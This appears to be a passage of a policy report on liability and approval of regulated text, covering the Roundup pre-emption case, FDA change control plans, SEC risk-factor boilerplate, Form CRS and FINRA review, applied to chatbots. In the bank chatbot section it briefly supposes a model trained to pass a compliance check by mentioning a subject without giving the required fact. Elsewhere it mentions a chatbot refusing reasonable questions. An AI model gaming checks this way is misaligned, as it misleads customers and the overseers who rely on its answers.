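In June 2026 the Court returned to the problem in a case about a pesticide label. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not put a cancer warning on the label. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which approves pesticide labels, had repeatedly concluded that Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, was unlikely to cause cancer, and it kept this view after the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen.

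In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award by seven votes to two. Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned for the majority that a manufacturer must use its EPA-approved label until the agency approves or requires another, so the approved label is itself a federal requirement. On this reasoning, a state jury that demands a cancer warning is imposing a different labelling requirement.

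Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, disagreed about what the requirement was. The statute forbids selling a pesticide without adequate warnings and provides that registration is no defence to an offence under the Act. She concluded that an approved label could still be unlawful, and that Missouri was enforcing the same duty that Congress had imposed. She pointed out that the EPA approved a Roundup label in 1999 and then fined Monsanto because the label failed to warn that the product could leak onto the user.

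Jackson also disputed that Monsanto needed the EPA's approval to add a cancer warning. The EPA had let manufacturers add cancer warnings for particular states without prior approval at least six times, and one of those manufacturers belonged to Bayer, Monsanto's parent company. The majority replied that the EPA's rules require approval for a cancer warning. It added that even if Monsanto could have acted alone, the EPA had not *required* the warning, so Missouri's demand would still add to the EPA's requirements.

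That last reply limits how far the case applies to drugs. Monsanto won because Congress had passed a clause requiring uniform pesticide labels, and the Court did not need to decide whether Monsanto could have complied with both sets of rules. Congress wrote a similar clause for medical devices but never for prescription drugs, so *Wyeth* still governs brand-name drug labels. For pesticides, Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026) reported that experts expected such a ruling to narrow the company's liability in tens of thousands of cases. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Company v. Daniel Anderson, et al* (2026), the justices vacated another Missouri judgment against the company and told the state court to reconsider it.

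### Liability without control over the words

Intuitively, a speaker who cannot change the words should not have to answer for them. A company that must print a text or face penalties has done nothing wrong by printing it, and Kavanaugh appealed to this intuition when he objected to penalising a company retroactively for doing what the government had required. The practical argument is that a jury sees one injured person and asks whether one more sentence would have helped, while an agency has to consider everyone who reads the label. In *Wyeth*, Justice Breyer voted with the majority but warned that lawsuits could interfere with the specific set of cautions the FDA wants, and noted the argument that they can raise prices until some patients can't afford the drug.

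Defenders of liability can accept all of this and reply that the company could still have analysed the injury reports, asked for a change, or stopped selling the product. The company usually knows more than the agency, and the prospect of a verdict gives it a reason to look. Former EPA officials (2026) argued in *Durnell* that states may be able to respond to new science faster than the EPA. Kavanaugh answered that manufacturers must already report new evidence of harm to the EPA, and that anyone can petition the agency and challenge a refusal in court. His answer seems stronger for glyphosate, which the EPA had examined many times, than for a risk like the one in *Wyeth*, which the regulator had barely considered.

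Stopping sales is the weakest of the three choices. If every generic maker had withdrawn metoclopramide, patients who needed it for a few weeks would have had to pay for the brand or go without. The duty to ask for a change is more promising, because generic makers were able to ask. A court could hold a company liable for keeping quiet about a danger even though the company didn't control the label. But an earlier Supreme Court decision, *Buckman* (2001), held that federal law pre-empts state claims for failing to communicate properly with the FDA, so only the government can enforce that duty and the patient receives no compensation.

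I would treat control over approved text as a matter of degree, including in a rule about chatbots. Wyeth could act alone, Monsanto could apply to the EPA, and a generic drug maker could only ask the FDA to approach another company.

It also matters why the speaker lacks control over the text. The law took that control away from generic drug makers, but a hospital gives it up by agreement when it rents a chatbot whose approved answers only the vendor can edit. The hospital could have negotiated for the right to remove a dangerous answer. If such a contract protected it from liability, every hospital would have a reason to sign one, and patients would be left with answers that nobody at their hospital could correct.

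### Approving changes to an AI device in advance

The routes in 21 CFR 314.70 assume that changes are occasional. Developers of software that learns from data may want to retrain it several times a year, and a full review each time would leave patients with the older, less accurate version for months. In December 2022 Congress authorised the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* with a medical device. The manufacturer describes its future changes in the plan, and can then make them without a new submission. The FDA's final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices, from December 2024, recommends three parts:

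1. *Description of modifications.* The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make.
2. *Modification protocol.* It explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update, and what score the new version must reach.
3. *Impact assessment.* It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

For example, a plan might cover software that raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care is about to deteriorate. It might allow the manufacturer to retrain the software on new patients' data to reduce false alarms, provided that it still catches at least as many real emergencies in a fixed set of test cases. A version that misses more of them fails the protocol, and the manufacturer may not release it under the plan. The plan does not cover a version that also recommends a drug dose, because the device has to stay within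 its intended use and the FDA never reviewed that function.

Drug law has had a modest version of this idea for years. A company may ask the FDA to approve a protocol of tests for a type of manufacturing change, and may then qualify for a lighter reporting route when it makes the change. The eCFR text provides for such protocols only for manufacturing changes, not for label changes. The limit makes sense because a laboratory can test whether a tablet from a new factory dissolves like the old one, but nobody can set a test in advance for a warning about a danger that doctors have not yet discovered.

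### A model that changes monthly and answers that do not

Suppose a hospital's chatbot answers patients' questions about Velotensin by choosing from 200 answers that the hospital's pharmacists have approved, and the vendor replaces the underlying model every month. The chatbot may not legally be a medical device, but it is a good test of whether a change control plan would work outside the cases the FDA designed it for.

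The pharmacists' approval of the 200 texts remains valid after each model update because the texts don't change, but their evidence that the chatbot chooses well does not carry over to the new model. April's model may answer "Can I crush the tablet?" with the text about swallowing tablets whole, and May's model may answer it with the text about taking them with food. Both texts are accurate, but the second could lead an elderly patient to stir a crushed tablet into yoghurt and faint.

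To deal with this, a plan could require the hospital to test each new model before patients use it, and to keep the old one if the new one fails. The size of the test matters a great deal. If a model chooses wrongly with probability *p*, its chance of answering *n* independent test questions without an error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A model that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without an error. At 50,000 questions a month, it would then give about 500 wrong answers each month.

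Monthly updates make this worse because each one gives a bad model another chance to pass. If all twelve models in a year had that 1% error rate, and the hospital wrote 300 new questions for each, the chance that at least one would pass is about 45%. The hospital could reduce the risk by using more questions, concentrating them on the dangerous topics, or updating less often. Updating less often takes the least work, and a hospital that gains little from a new model should probably do that.

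The hospital may not control how or when its model changes. A device manufacturer that writes a change control plan normally decides how to retrain its own software, so it can describe the changes in advance. The hospital knows only that the vendor will change something, and a plan to install whatever the vendor releases does not describe a modification that anyone could assess. The hospital would need a contract that lets it stay on a tested version, gives it notice of each change and leaves it enough time to test. If the vendor switches off old versions after a month, the hospital must accept an untested model or shut the service down.

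Even a perfect plan for the model would not stop the approved answers from going out of date. If Velotensin's maker adds the fainting warning to its label, the chatbot will keep giving the old answer until someone changes it, however well it chooses among the approved answers. A newer model might have learned about the danger from other sources and still be unable to mention it. The hospital needs something closer to the quick route for drug labels. A named pharmacist should be able to add a warning or withdraw an answer the same day, with full review afterwards, while any new claim of benefit waits for approval. Withdrawing an answer can also do harm if a patient who asks about a missed dose gets no reply and takes two tablets, so the pharmacist should replace the answer with a referral to a person.

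## Company disclosure with required subjects and free wording

A US company that sells shares to the public writes nearly all of its own disclosure. Regulation S-K, a set of SEC rules dating from 1982, lists the subjects the company must cover, including its business, lawsuits, executive pay and the risks to investors. The rules seldom prescribe exact wording, and no official has to approve the text, whereas the FDA must approve a drug label. If the text misleads investors, the SEC can bring a case and the investors can sue.

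### What the rules fix

The rule on the use of proceeds, which Deloitte reprints, requires a company to state in its own words what it will spend investors' money on and roughly how much will go to each purpose. A company with no specific plan can't leave the subject out. It must say that it has no such plan and explain why it is raising money anyway.

Even the cover statement that the SEC has not approved the securities has no fixed wording. A company may use either of the rule's two samples or write its own version in clear, plain language. One sample states that no commission has "passed upon the adequacy or accuracy" of the prospectus. The other states that none has determined whether it is "truthful or complete", which most people would find easier to understand.

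SEC staff review some filings and send the company written comments, for example asking it to explain a figure or make a vague risk more specific. The company replies or revises the document, sometimes over several rounds, and the SEC later publishes the letters. The law requires staff to review each listed company at least once every three years, and many annual reports therefore receive no comments.

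The main control is liability after disclosure. A false statement or misleading omission matters in law if it is *material*, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Buyers who sue over a prospectus generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, but investors who sue for fraud over an annual report must prove intent or recklessness.

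### The safe harbour for forecasts

Liability can discourage a company from telling investors what it expects to happen. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as a forecast of next year's sales. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate* (2018) describes two ways a company can qualify. The first is to accompany the forecast with "meaningful" cautionary language that identifies important factors that could cause the result to differ from the forecast. A judge can then dismiss the lawsuit early, without examining what the company knew. Without such language, the company is still protected unless the investors prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false, but this second route may expose the company to a costly search through its records. The safe harbour does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public.

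Congress did not define "meaningful", but the committee report on the bill ruled out boilerplate, meaning standard wording reused with little regard to the particular case. Courts also reject boilerplate. Katten's *Recent cases clarify when risk disclosures trigger liability* cites a 2010 appeal, *Slayton v. American Express*, in which the court required companies to show that their cautionary language "was not boilerplate and conveyed substantive information". American Express still won by the second route, because the investors had not alleged enough to show that it knew its forecast was false.

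A warning can also mislead if the event it describes has already happened, as when a company warns that it *might* lose a major customer that left last month. Lawyers call this a hypothetical risk factor. *Forward-Looking Statements* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused the safe harbour to such a warning. Investors had sued the toy company Funko over its statements about its ability to manage inventory. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, has been more lenient, reasoning that a reasonable investor would not read a warning about the future as a description of the present.

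### Why a careful lawyer copies

Suppose the company that makes Velotensin, the fictional blood pressure tablet, buys its active ingredient from a single factory. Its lawyer could draft the risk factor in two ways.

- *Boilerplate:* "Interruptions in supply could materially harm our business."
- *Specific:* "One factory in Ohio makes all of the active ingredient in Velotensin, which provides 70% of our revenue. We hold enough for four months, and a replacement supplier would need at least a year to start production."

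An investor learns far more from the specific version and might decide not to buy the shares. But only the boilerplate would cover a port strike that stops shipments of the tablets' packaging. The specific version also contains four facts that could be wrong or go out of date. A lawyer who wants to protect the company will probably keep the boilerplate, and may add the specific version and a dozen other risks for safety.

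Judges say they want specific warnings, but they have been less likely to find risk factors inadequate when the disclosures were longer and less specific. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate* bases this finding on more than 500 judicial opinions from 1996 to 2015 about companies' requests to dismiss lawsuits over forecasts. The judges' most common reason for finding risk factors inadequate was that the company had left out a material risk, which gives companies a reason to list more. One judge approved Motorola's risk factors partly because they were more than eight pages long. Another accepted a company's language because it was "virtually identical" to language that an appeals court had approved.

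The same working paper found that SEC staff were less likely to comment on risk factors that resembled those of other companies in the industry. This may be because the staff specialise by industry and treat the usual text as adequate. A director at a Big Four accounting firm said that the firm keeps a database of clients' disclosures and SEC comments, and uses it to estimate how likely a draft is to attract a comment letter. These findings are correlations, and the court sample includes only companies that were sued. They therefore don't prove that padding a report reduces a company's legal risk, but a lawyer who believes it does will still pad the report.

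Warnings also tend to accumulate. A 2007 study by Nelson and Pritchard, discussed in *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020), found that companies revised their cautionary language more when their risk of being sued was higher, but did not remove the old warnings when the risk fell. Employees get little credit for deleting a warning and may have to explain the decision in court.

### Twice as long, and more alike

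The best evidence on the overall trend comes from *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017). A 10-K is the annual report that a US public company files with the SEC. The paper covers 75,991 of them, filed by 10,452 companies between 1996 and 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000.

The study measured boilerplate by counting the words in sentences that contained a four-word phrase extremely common across all companies in a given year. That count roughly tripled over the period, growing faster than the length of the reports. In the median report, 29% of the words were in such sentences, and 67% were in sentences that contained an eight-word phrase carried over from the company's previous report. Specific names, places, dates and figures became rarer relative to the length of the text.

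To find out what the extra words were about, Dyer and colleagues used a statistical method that groups words into topics by how often they appear together. Three of the 150 topics accounted for almost all the growth: the fair value of assets, internal financial controls, and risk factors. The amount of text on each jumped in the year a new disclosure requirement took effect. Companies to which a requirement was probably less relevant often complied with especially generic and repetitive text.

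Litigation risk explained little of the upward trend in their data. Lawyers may still pad reports out of fear, since a constant fear could make reports long without making them longer every year. More plausibly, reports grow because each new required subject adds a section, and fear of liability influences how companies write it. Fear may also have grown at times. The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020) cites a study in which risk factors grew by more than 50% from 2006 to 2014, while the rest of the report grew by about 10%. The study argues that companies disclosed more immaterial risks as lawsuits became more likely during and after the 2008 financial crisis.

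### The case for repeating yourself

Repetition also lets a reader compare a company's nearly identical reports from two years and look only at what changed. *Lazy Prices* is the strongest evidence that these changes are worth finding.

Cohen and colleagues compared each US company's annual and quarterly reports with those of the year before, from 1995 to 2014. One of their four measures, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in both together:

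*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The researchers illustrate the similarity measure with three short sentences. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of six words and score 0.83. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect weakness in sales" share two of eight and score 0.25. The researchers then ranked companies by how similar their reports were over time and simulated an investor who bought shares in the companies that had changed their reports least and bet against those that had changed them most.

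This investor would have earned between 0.34 and 0.58 percentage points a month more than standard models of risk predict. Using only changes to the risk factors section, the figure was 1.88 points a month, or more than 22% a year, but this was a simulation and an investor shouldn't expect to earn that today. More important for this report, a few altered words often preceded real trouble. About 86% of the changes were negative in tone, and changes also predicted lower profits and bankruptcies.

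The medical company Baxter, for example, mentioned possible "additional charges" related to an infusion pump in its report for 2008. In the report for 2009, filed on 23 February 2010, these became "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price did not react. *The New York Times* reported in late April that the FDA was tightening its rules for such pumps, and in early May that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares fell more than 20% in the two weeks around those articles.

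In Cohen and colleagues' full sample, too, prices barely moved on the day of filing. The predictive effect was weaker when more investors had downloaded the current and previous reports together, presumably to compare them. Standard text therefore helps people who compare versions, which most investors apparently did not do. The result also supports only a company's repetition of its own wording. Baxter's change was visible because Baxter had repeated its own earlier sentence. If it had copied a competitor's warning about product recalls, the comparison would have revealed much less about Baxter.

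Investors use software to compare thousands of reports, and companies have changed their wording in response. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang used the SEC's download records to estimate how many of a report's readers were machines. Machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from about 360,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that carry a negative meaning in finance, and investors' software began to use it. Companies with many machine readers then used fewer of the listed words, compared with their use of negative words from an older, general-purpose list, though no law required them to. Such a list becomes less useful as a measure of bad news once companies know which words are on it.

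### Shorter sentences, longer sections

The SEC has tried several times to make companies write for ordinary readers. Since 1998 its plain-English rule has covered the front cover, summary and risk factors of a prospectus. The rule calls for short sentences, everyday words and the active voice, and discourages legal jargon and double negatives, but it does little to limit length. Dyer and colleagues found that annual reports became somewhat easier to read between 1998 and 2000, probably because of this rule, and then harder every year afterwards. By their measure, the median report in their sample required about 21 years of formal education.

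In 2020 the SEC changed the risk-factor rule to require companies to discuss "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones. The current text, reprinted in FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors* (2025), discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company. Any they do list must go at the end of the section, under the heading "General Risk Factors". A company whose risk factors run to more than 15 pages must add a summary of no more than two pages near the front. The SEC estimated that about 40% of companies exceeded 15 pages, and hoped that some would cut their text to avoid writing the summary.

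Several companies and trade groups had told the SEC that risk factors were long because companies feared lawsuits. One warned that a risk under the "general" heading might no longer count as meaningful cautionary language, so companies would label most of their risks as specific. The SEC kept the heading and acknowledged that the page threshold would shorten risk factors only where companies wanted to avoid a summary more than they feared being sued.

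Most large companies evidently did not shorten their risk factor sections. *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an early review of 88 companies that found risk factors were getting longer. SEC chair Paul Atkins conceded in a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, that far more companies had kept their long sections and added a summary at the top than had cut them. As a commissioner in 2005, he had supported extending risk factors to annual reports, when he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night".

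Atkins suggested two remedies. The SEC or the company could publish a separate list of risks that affect nearly every business, such as natural disasters and new laws, and the annual report could refer to it. Or the SEC could declare that a company is not liable for failing to mention the effects of widely publicised events that are likely to affect most companies. Labaton's *SEC Risk Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain and Are Certainly Troubling* responds to the first idea by arguing that companies may still want their own exhaustive list, because they rely on it when investors sue. This is a good objection, and it makes the second idea look more promising, since protection from liability would remove one reason for the list. But a company might then treat a serious problem of its own as part of a general one. For example, a widespread drought may ruin a company whose only factory is beside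 a drying river.

The SEC's other recent proposals mostly reduce what companies must cover or how often they must report. Atkins opened a review of all of Regulation S-K in January 2026, with *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*. He puts the cost of filing annual reports at $2.7 billion a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026). In May the agency proposed to let companies report every six months instead of every quarter, according to RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *United States SEC proposes significant public offering reforms* (2026) describes another May proposal, which would extend reduced disclosure to most public companies. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) would remove climate as a required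 subject. In November the agency proposed to concentrate pay disclosure on the chief executive and the chief financial officer. Existing pay rules remain in force while the public comments, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

Deleting a subject should shorten reports, because new subjects were what lengthened them. It won't make the remaining risk factors any more specific.

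### Form CRS, where the SEC wrote the questions

The SEC sets stricter rules for the wording of disclosures to customers who are about to hire a stockbroker or an investment adviser. Since the summer of 2020, these firms have had to give ordinary investors a document called Form CRS, the customer relationship summary. It can be up to two pages long, or four if a firm is both a broker and an adviser and describes both services in one document. Separate review rules cover brokers' other messages to customers.

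The SEC prescribes the order and the headings, most of which are questions, such as "What fees will I pay?" The firm answers in its own words under most headings, but the SEC prescribes the wording in a few places, including a reminder that customers pay fees whether they make or lose money. The firm must answer yes or no when the form asks whether it or its professionals have a legal or disciplinary history. The form also includes questions for customers to ask the firm, such as how its conflicts of interest might affect them.

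The SEC's first draft, in 2018, prescribed much more of the wording. The research organisation RAND tested that draft for the SEC with a national survey and a smaller set of interviews. Nearly 90% of those surveyed expected the form to help them make better-informed decisions about accounts and services. In the interviews, however, people had trouble with terms such as "fiduciary" and with the difference between a broker's legal duties and an adviser's. Kleimann Communication Group found similar confusion in 15 long interviews for groups including AARP, which represents older Americans. Fifteen interviews can't show how common a misunderstanding is, but they can show that a sentence is easy to misread. The survey's favourable answers would not have revealed this, because people can find a document helpful and still misunderstand it.

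Firms complained instead that some of the draft's compulsory sentences did not describe their business accurately. In the final version, adopted in 2019, the SEC replaced much of the prescribed wording with questions that firms could answer in their own words. The answers still appear in the same place in every firm's form, so a customer can compare two firms' fees side by side.

The SEC has focused its enforcement on whether firms file the form and give it to customers. In July 2021 it announced settlements with 27 firms that had failed to do so on time, with penalties from $10,000 to $97,523, and in February 2022 it announced 12 more settlements. Some of these firms had also left out required content. In December 2021 SEC staff reported problems with the text itself, including firms that had altered or omitted the disciplinary question. An inspector can establish in minutes that a form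 is missing or that a firm with a disciplinary record has answered "no". Showing that a paragraph about conflicts of interest is too vague to be useful takes much longer, which may be why the SEC has punished so few firms for vague wording.

### When a model writes the disclosure

Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to answer questions about its investment funds. A rule requires the chatbot to cover fees, possible losses, limits on withdrawals and the bank's own financial interest, and makes the bank liable if an answer misleads a customer. The chatbot writes its own sentences. This approach suits a chatbot better than the one used for drug labels, because nobody has to predict the questions or approve the answers beforehand.

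A customer asks, "Can I have my money back by March?" The useful reply is that the fund requires 90 days' notice, so she would have to apply this week. The bank's lawyers can't tell which omission a court will later consider material, and an extra warning costs the bank almost nothing. So they instruct the model to cover all four subjects every time, then add market falls, tax, exchange rates and the possibility of error. With eight warnings of 30 words each, she must read 240 words around one sentence about notice. By her third question she will probably skip the warnings, including the one about the deadline.

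The bank could use Atkins's first idea and put the general risks on one page that customers see before they start. Each answer would then contain only the warnings that might change what this customer does next. The bank will resist this unless the law protects it when it leaves the general risks out of each answer. A limit on length would help only if the rule also specified which risks must stay in, since the SEC's two-page summary has mostly been added to the long version.

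A general disclaimer should not protect the bank from an error it already knows about. Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes, and some legislatures now prescribe notices. If the bank's records show that the model regularly gives the wrong notice period for one fund, "may make mistakes" describes a known error as a hypothetical risk factor, and the bank should correct the answer or stop giving it.

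Holding a company liable afterwards also depends on somebody finding the misleading statement. Every investor can read the same annual report, and researchers could compare two decades of reports, but a chatbot gives each customer a private answer. If a thousand customers each lose $200 after receiving differently worded advice, none has much reason to sue alone, and they may struggle to sue together because they did not all rely on one statement. So the bank would have to keep the conversations, and a regulator would need the power to examine them.

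Software could check those records for the four required subjects, but a model trained to pass the check could learn to mention withdrawals without giving the date. A partial solution, based on Form CRS, is for the rule to require the value itself for facts that have a definite value, such as a fee, a notice period or a disciplinary record. Software can then compare that value with the bank's own records. People would still have to judge whether the rest of the answer gave the customer a fair picture, and testing that would mean asking customers what they understood.

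## Broker advertising and approval before use

A US brokerage firm is responsible for its advertising, and a qualified supervisor must review and approve most of its advertising messages before they reach their audience. This is called pre-use approval. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision, sets the requirement. In July 2026 FINRA proposed letting firms decide for themselves which messages need pre-use approval, partly because firms now write with generative AI.

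### Who must approve what

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* sorts a firm's written messages into three categories by audience. *Correspondence* goes to 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30-day period, and a *retail communication* goes to more than 25. An *institutional communication* goes only to institutions, such as governments and large employee benefit plans. The rule change described in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 12-29* reduced six earlier categories to these three.

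Every message must be fair and balanced, and none may be false, exaggerated or misleading. Supervision differs by class. A registered principal, meaning a supervisor with a FINRA qualification, must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it, and the qualification must match the product. For example, FINRA explains in its published answers to firms' questions that a principal registered only for investment companies and variable contracts can't approve an advertisement for a business development company, a type of fund that invests in smaller businesses. For correspondence and institutional messages, the firm writes its own review procedures, trains its staff and checks that they comply, but nobody has to read each message before it goes out.

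FINRA doesn't require a principal to approve a retail communication that neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products, such as a summary of the day's trading. Posts in interactive online forums, where people talk in real time, don't need approval either. Similarly, a script that a broker reads at seminars needs approval if the broker uses it with more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, but the firm supervises live conversation through training and follow-up.

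Only some retail communications must also be filed with FINRA. For its first year, a new firm must file anything it publishes widely at least 10 business days before first use. Every firm must do the same for advertisements that rank a fund's performance in a category the fund company created, and cannot use them until it has made any changes FINRA wants. Firms must file most other fund advertisements within 10 business days after first use.

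The rule also lets a firm update the figures in a template it has already filed without filing again. If another firm has filed an advertisement and FINRA has replied that it appears to meet the standards, a firm can use that advertisement without its own principal's approval, as long as it makes no material changes.

### One chatbot, three messages

FINRA holds firms responsible for their messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Its guidance of May 2024 adds that a chatbot's messages may belong to any of the three classes, depending on their nature and on how many people receive them. This is difficult to apply. Suppose a brokerage firm's chatbot produces these messages in one morning:

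- *To one customer, privately:* "Harbor Income has the lowest fee of our bond funds and would suit your goal."
- *To every customer who opens the app:* "Shares rose 1% yesterday after the inflation figures. Our Harbor Growth fund rose 2%."
- *Under the firm's public social media post, in reply to a question:* "Yes, you can sell at any time without a penalty."

The private answer goes to one person, so it is correspondence and nobody has to approve it. Because it recommends an investment, the firm must also comply with the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, which governs recommendations to retail customers. If 5,000 customers ask much the same question in a month and the chatbot sends them all one stored sentence, that sentence is a retail communication and a principal must approve it. If the chatbot instead composes a slightly different sentence for each customer, the firm can argue that it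 has sent 5,000 separate pieces of correspondence, because the rule's definitions don't settle when two wordings count as the same communication. The stored sentence is easier to check but gets stricter supervision, which gives the firm a reason to choose the riskier design.

The app message is a retail communication. Its first sentence alone would be exempt from approval as market commentary. The second promotes one of the firm's funds, so a principal must approve the message before customers see it. The firm therefore can't tell whether a message needs approval until the model has written it. If the model writes a new message at six every morning, either a principal must be available to approve it before it is sent, or the firm needs a reliable way to stop the model from mentioning the firm's products.

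The public reply is also a retail communication, but it counts as an interactive post and needs no approval. It may stay under the original post for years, where later readers will treat it much like any other advertisement. FINRA calls content that stays up this way "static" and normally requires a principal to approve it, but now accepts that the line between static and interactive content has blurred.

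### What sign-off misses

A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it with FINRA, so any fault FINRA's staff then find is one the principal failed to correct. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), which sets out the July proposal, gives the results for 177,399 required filings from 2023 to 2025.

| Required filings, 2023–2025 | Number | Noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| All filings before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
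| Pre-use filings from firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
| Pre-use filings of fund rankings and comparisons | 1,315 | 13% |
| All filings after first use | 172,898 | 10% |

FINRA counts technical errors and misleading claims together as "noncompliant", so the share of these advertisements likely to deceive anyone may have been far below 10%. Still, about 17,000 of the post-use filings had some fault after a qualified person had approved them, and the public could already see them.

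The table shows how often an approved advertisement still had a fault. It can't show what share of faults principals miss, because FINRA has no count of the faults they corrected before approval. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts still have a fault after sign-off. That 10% rate would mean the principal missed one in five faulty drafts if 50 had a fault originally, but five in six if only 12 did.

The gap between the pre-use rate of 24% and the post-use rate of 10% is also poor evidence on whether FINRA should review advertisements before or after use, because the two groups of filers are too different. New firms made 29% of the pre-use filings and 889 of the roughly 1,080 faulty ones. Without them, the pre-use rate falls to about 6%, which is below the post-use rate. New firms must file everything they publish widely, while established firms generally have to file only advertisements for certain products.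 A few large firms also dominate the totals. The 593 firms in the data filed an average of 299 communications each, but the median firm filed eight.

Even with identical filers, the rates would describe the advertisements as they arrived at FINRA, not how much harm the review prevented. The harm prevented depends largely on how long a faulty advertisement runs before FINRA objects, and FINRA has become much faster.

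| Average review time in business days | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed before first use | 40 | 29 | 17 |
| Filed after first use | 38 | 25 | 15 |

The rule lets a firm file an advertisement 10 business days after first use. On these averages, a firm that did so could have run the advertisement for 48 business days in 2023 before hearing from FINRA, and for 25, or about five weeks, in 2025. Filing before use doesn't always prevent a firm from running an unreviewed advertisement. Firms must withhold fund rankings until they have made FINRA's changes, but new firms need only file 10 business days before use. Because the average pre-use review takes 17 business days, a new firm can apparently publish an advertisement seven business days before it receives FINRA's comments.

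FINRA proposes to let firms publish fund rankings before filing them, partly because only 13% of rankings were faulty, compared with 24% of all pre-use filings. That comparison is doubtful because the 24% is so high only because of new firms. About 10% of the ordinary fund advertisements filed after use were faulty, so rankings did slightly worse than the group they would join. A better argument for the change is that FINRA found only 176 faulty rankings in three years.

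The 69% figure matters most for anyone designing an approval process for AI. New firms also needed a principal's approval, and in 69% of cases the principal approved something that broke the rules. FINRA takes the high rate as evidence that its first-year review is useful, which seems right. A signature shows only that someone accepted the text, and that person may not yet know what to look for.

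### Messages that nobody recorded

A principal can approve only what passes through the firm's systems. For years, many brokers and bankers discussed business by text message and WhatsApp on their own phones, which their firms did not record. This practice, called off-channel messaging, is the main way around broker supervision. Much of it would not have needed a principal's approval, because it would have counted as correspondence or internal discussion. But SEC rules require firms to keep their business messages, and firms need those records to supervise their brokers.

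In December 2021 J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. According to the SEC, the people using personal phones included managing directors and senior supervisors responsible for making others comply. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms, and the CFTC announced more than $710 million the same day. In August 2024, 26 firms agreed to pay the SEC about $393 million, and in January 2025 another 12 agreed to pay $63 million. By then total penalties had passed $2 billion at the SEC and $1.2 billion at the CFTC.

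The firms paid penalties for failing to keep and supervise messages, whether or not the messages contained anything false. These cases identified few injured investors, which is a fair objection to them, but nobody can tell whether investors were injured without the messages. The SEC also complained that J.P. Morgan's missing records had hampered other investigations. These reasons justify the duty to keep records better than they justify penalties of this size.

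The SEC's campaign then slowed. Two commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had urged the agency in September 2024 to rethink its approach, and Uyeda became acting chairman a week after the January 2025 settlements. Sullivan (2026), in *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not*, contrasts the SEC with FINRA, which still expects firms to control the channels their staff use. FINRA's *Communications with the Public* advises firms to block apps and features that prevent recordkeeping, and to suspend brokers from digital channels if they break the firm's policy. It also reports that some firms recently checked too small a sample of messages, or never reviewed messages in languages other than English in which they did business. Others used social media influencers without approving their static posts beforehand or keeping copies.

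FINRA also expects firms to supervise and retain their chatbots' conversations with investors, but a broker can avoid an approved chatbot as easily as an approved phone. If the firm's chatbot refuses too many reasonable questions, she can ask a different one on her own phone and text the answer to her client. The firm may not see that message, and even thorough testing of its own system doesn't cover the answer.

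### The July 2026 proposal

FINRA has proposed replacing universal approval of retail communications with what it calls risk-based supervision. Each firm would write procedures specifying which messages a principal must approve before use. The proposal lists eight factors to consider, including the complexity of the product, the preparer's qualifications, the distribution method, and whether the message makes a recommendation or includes performance figures. A firm that doesn't review every message beforehand would have to train its staff, monitor whether they follow the procedures, and keep evidence of this for FINRA. The same standard would apply to interactive and static posts. Research reports for retail investors would still need approval before use.

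The proposal would also remove some specific disclosure requirements and rely instead on the general duty to be fair and balanced. For example, a retail communication that recommends a security must currently disclose whether the person who prepared it has a financial interest in that security. FINRA would tighten one rule, the first-year filing requirement, by starting the year at a new firm's first filing. New firms made their first filing an average of 111 business days after joining, by which time much of the review year had passed.

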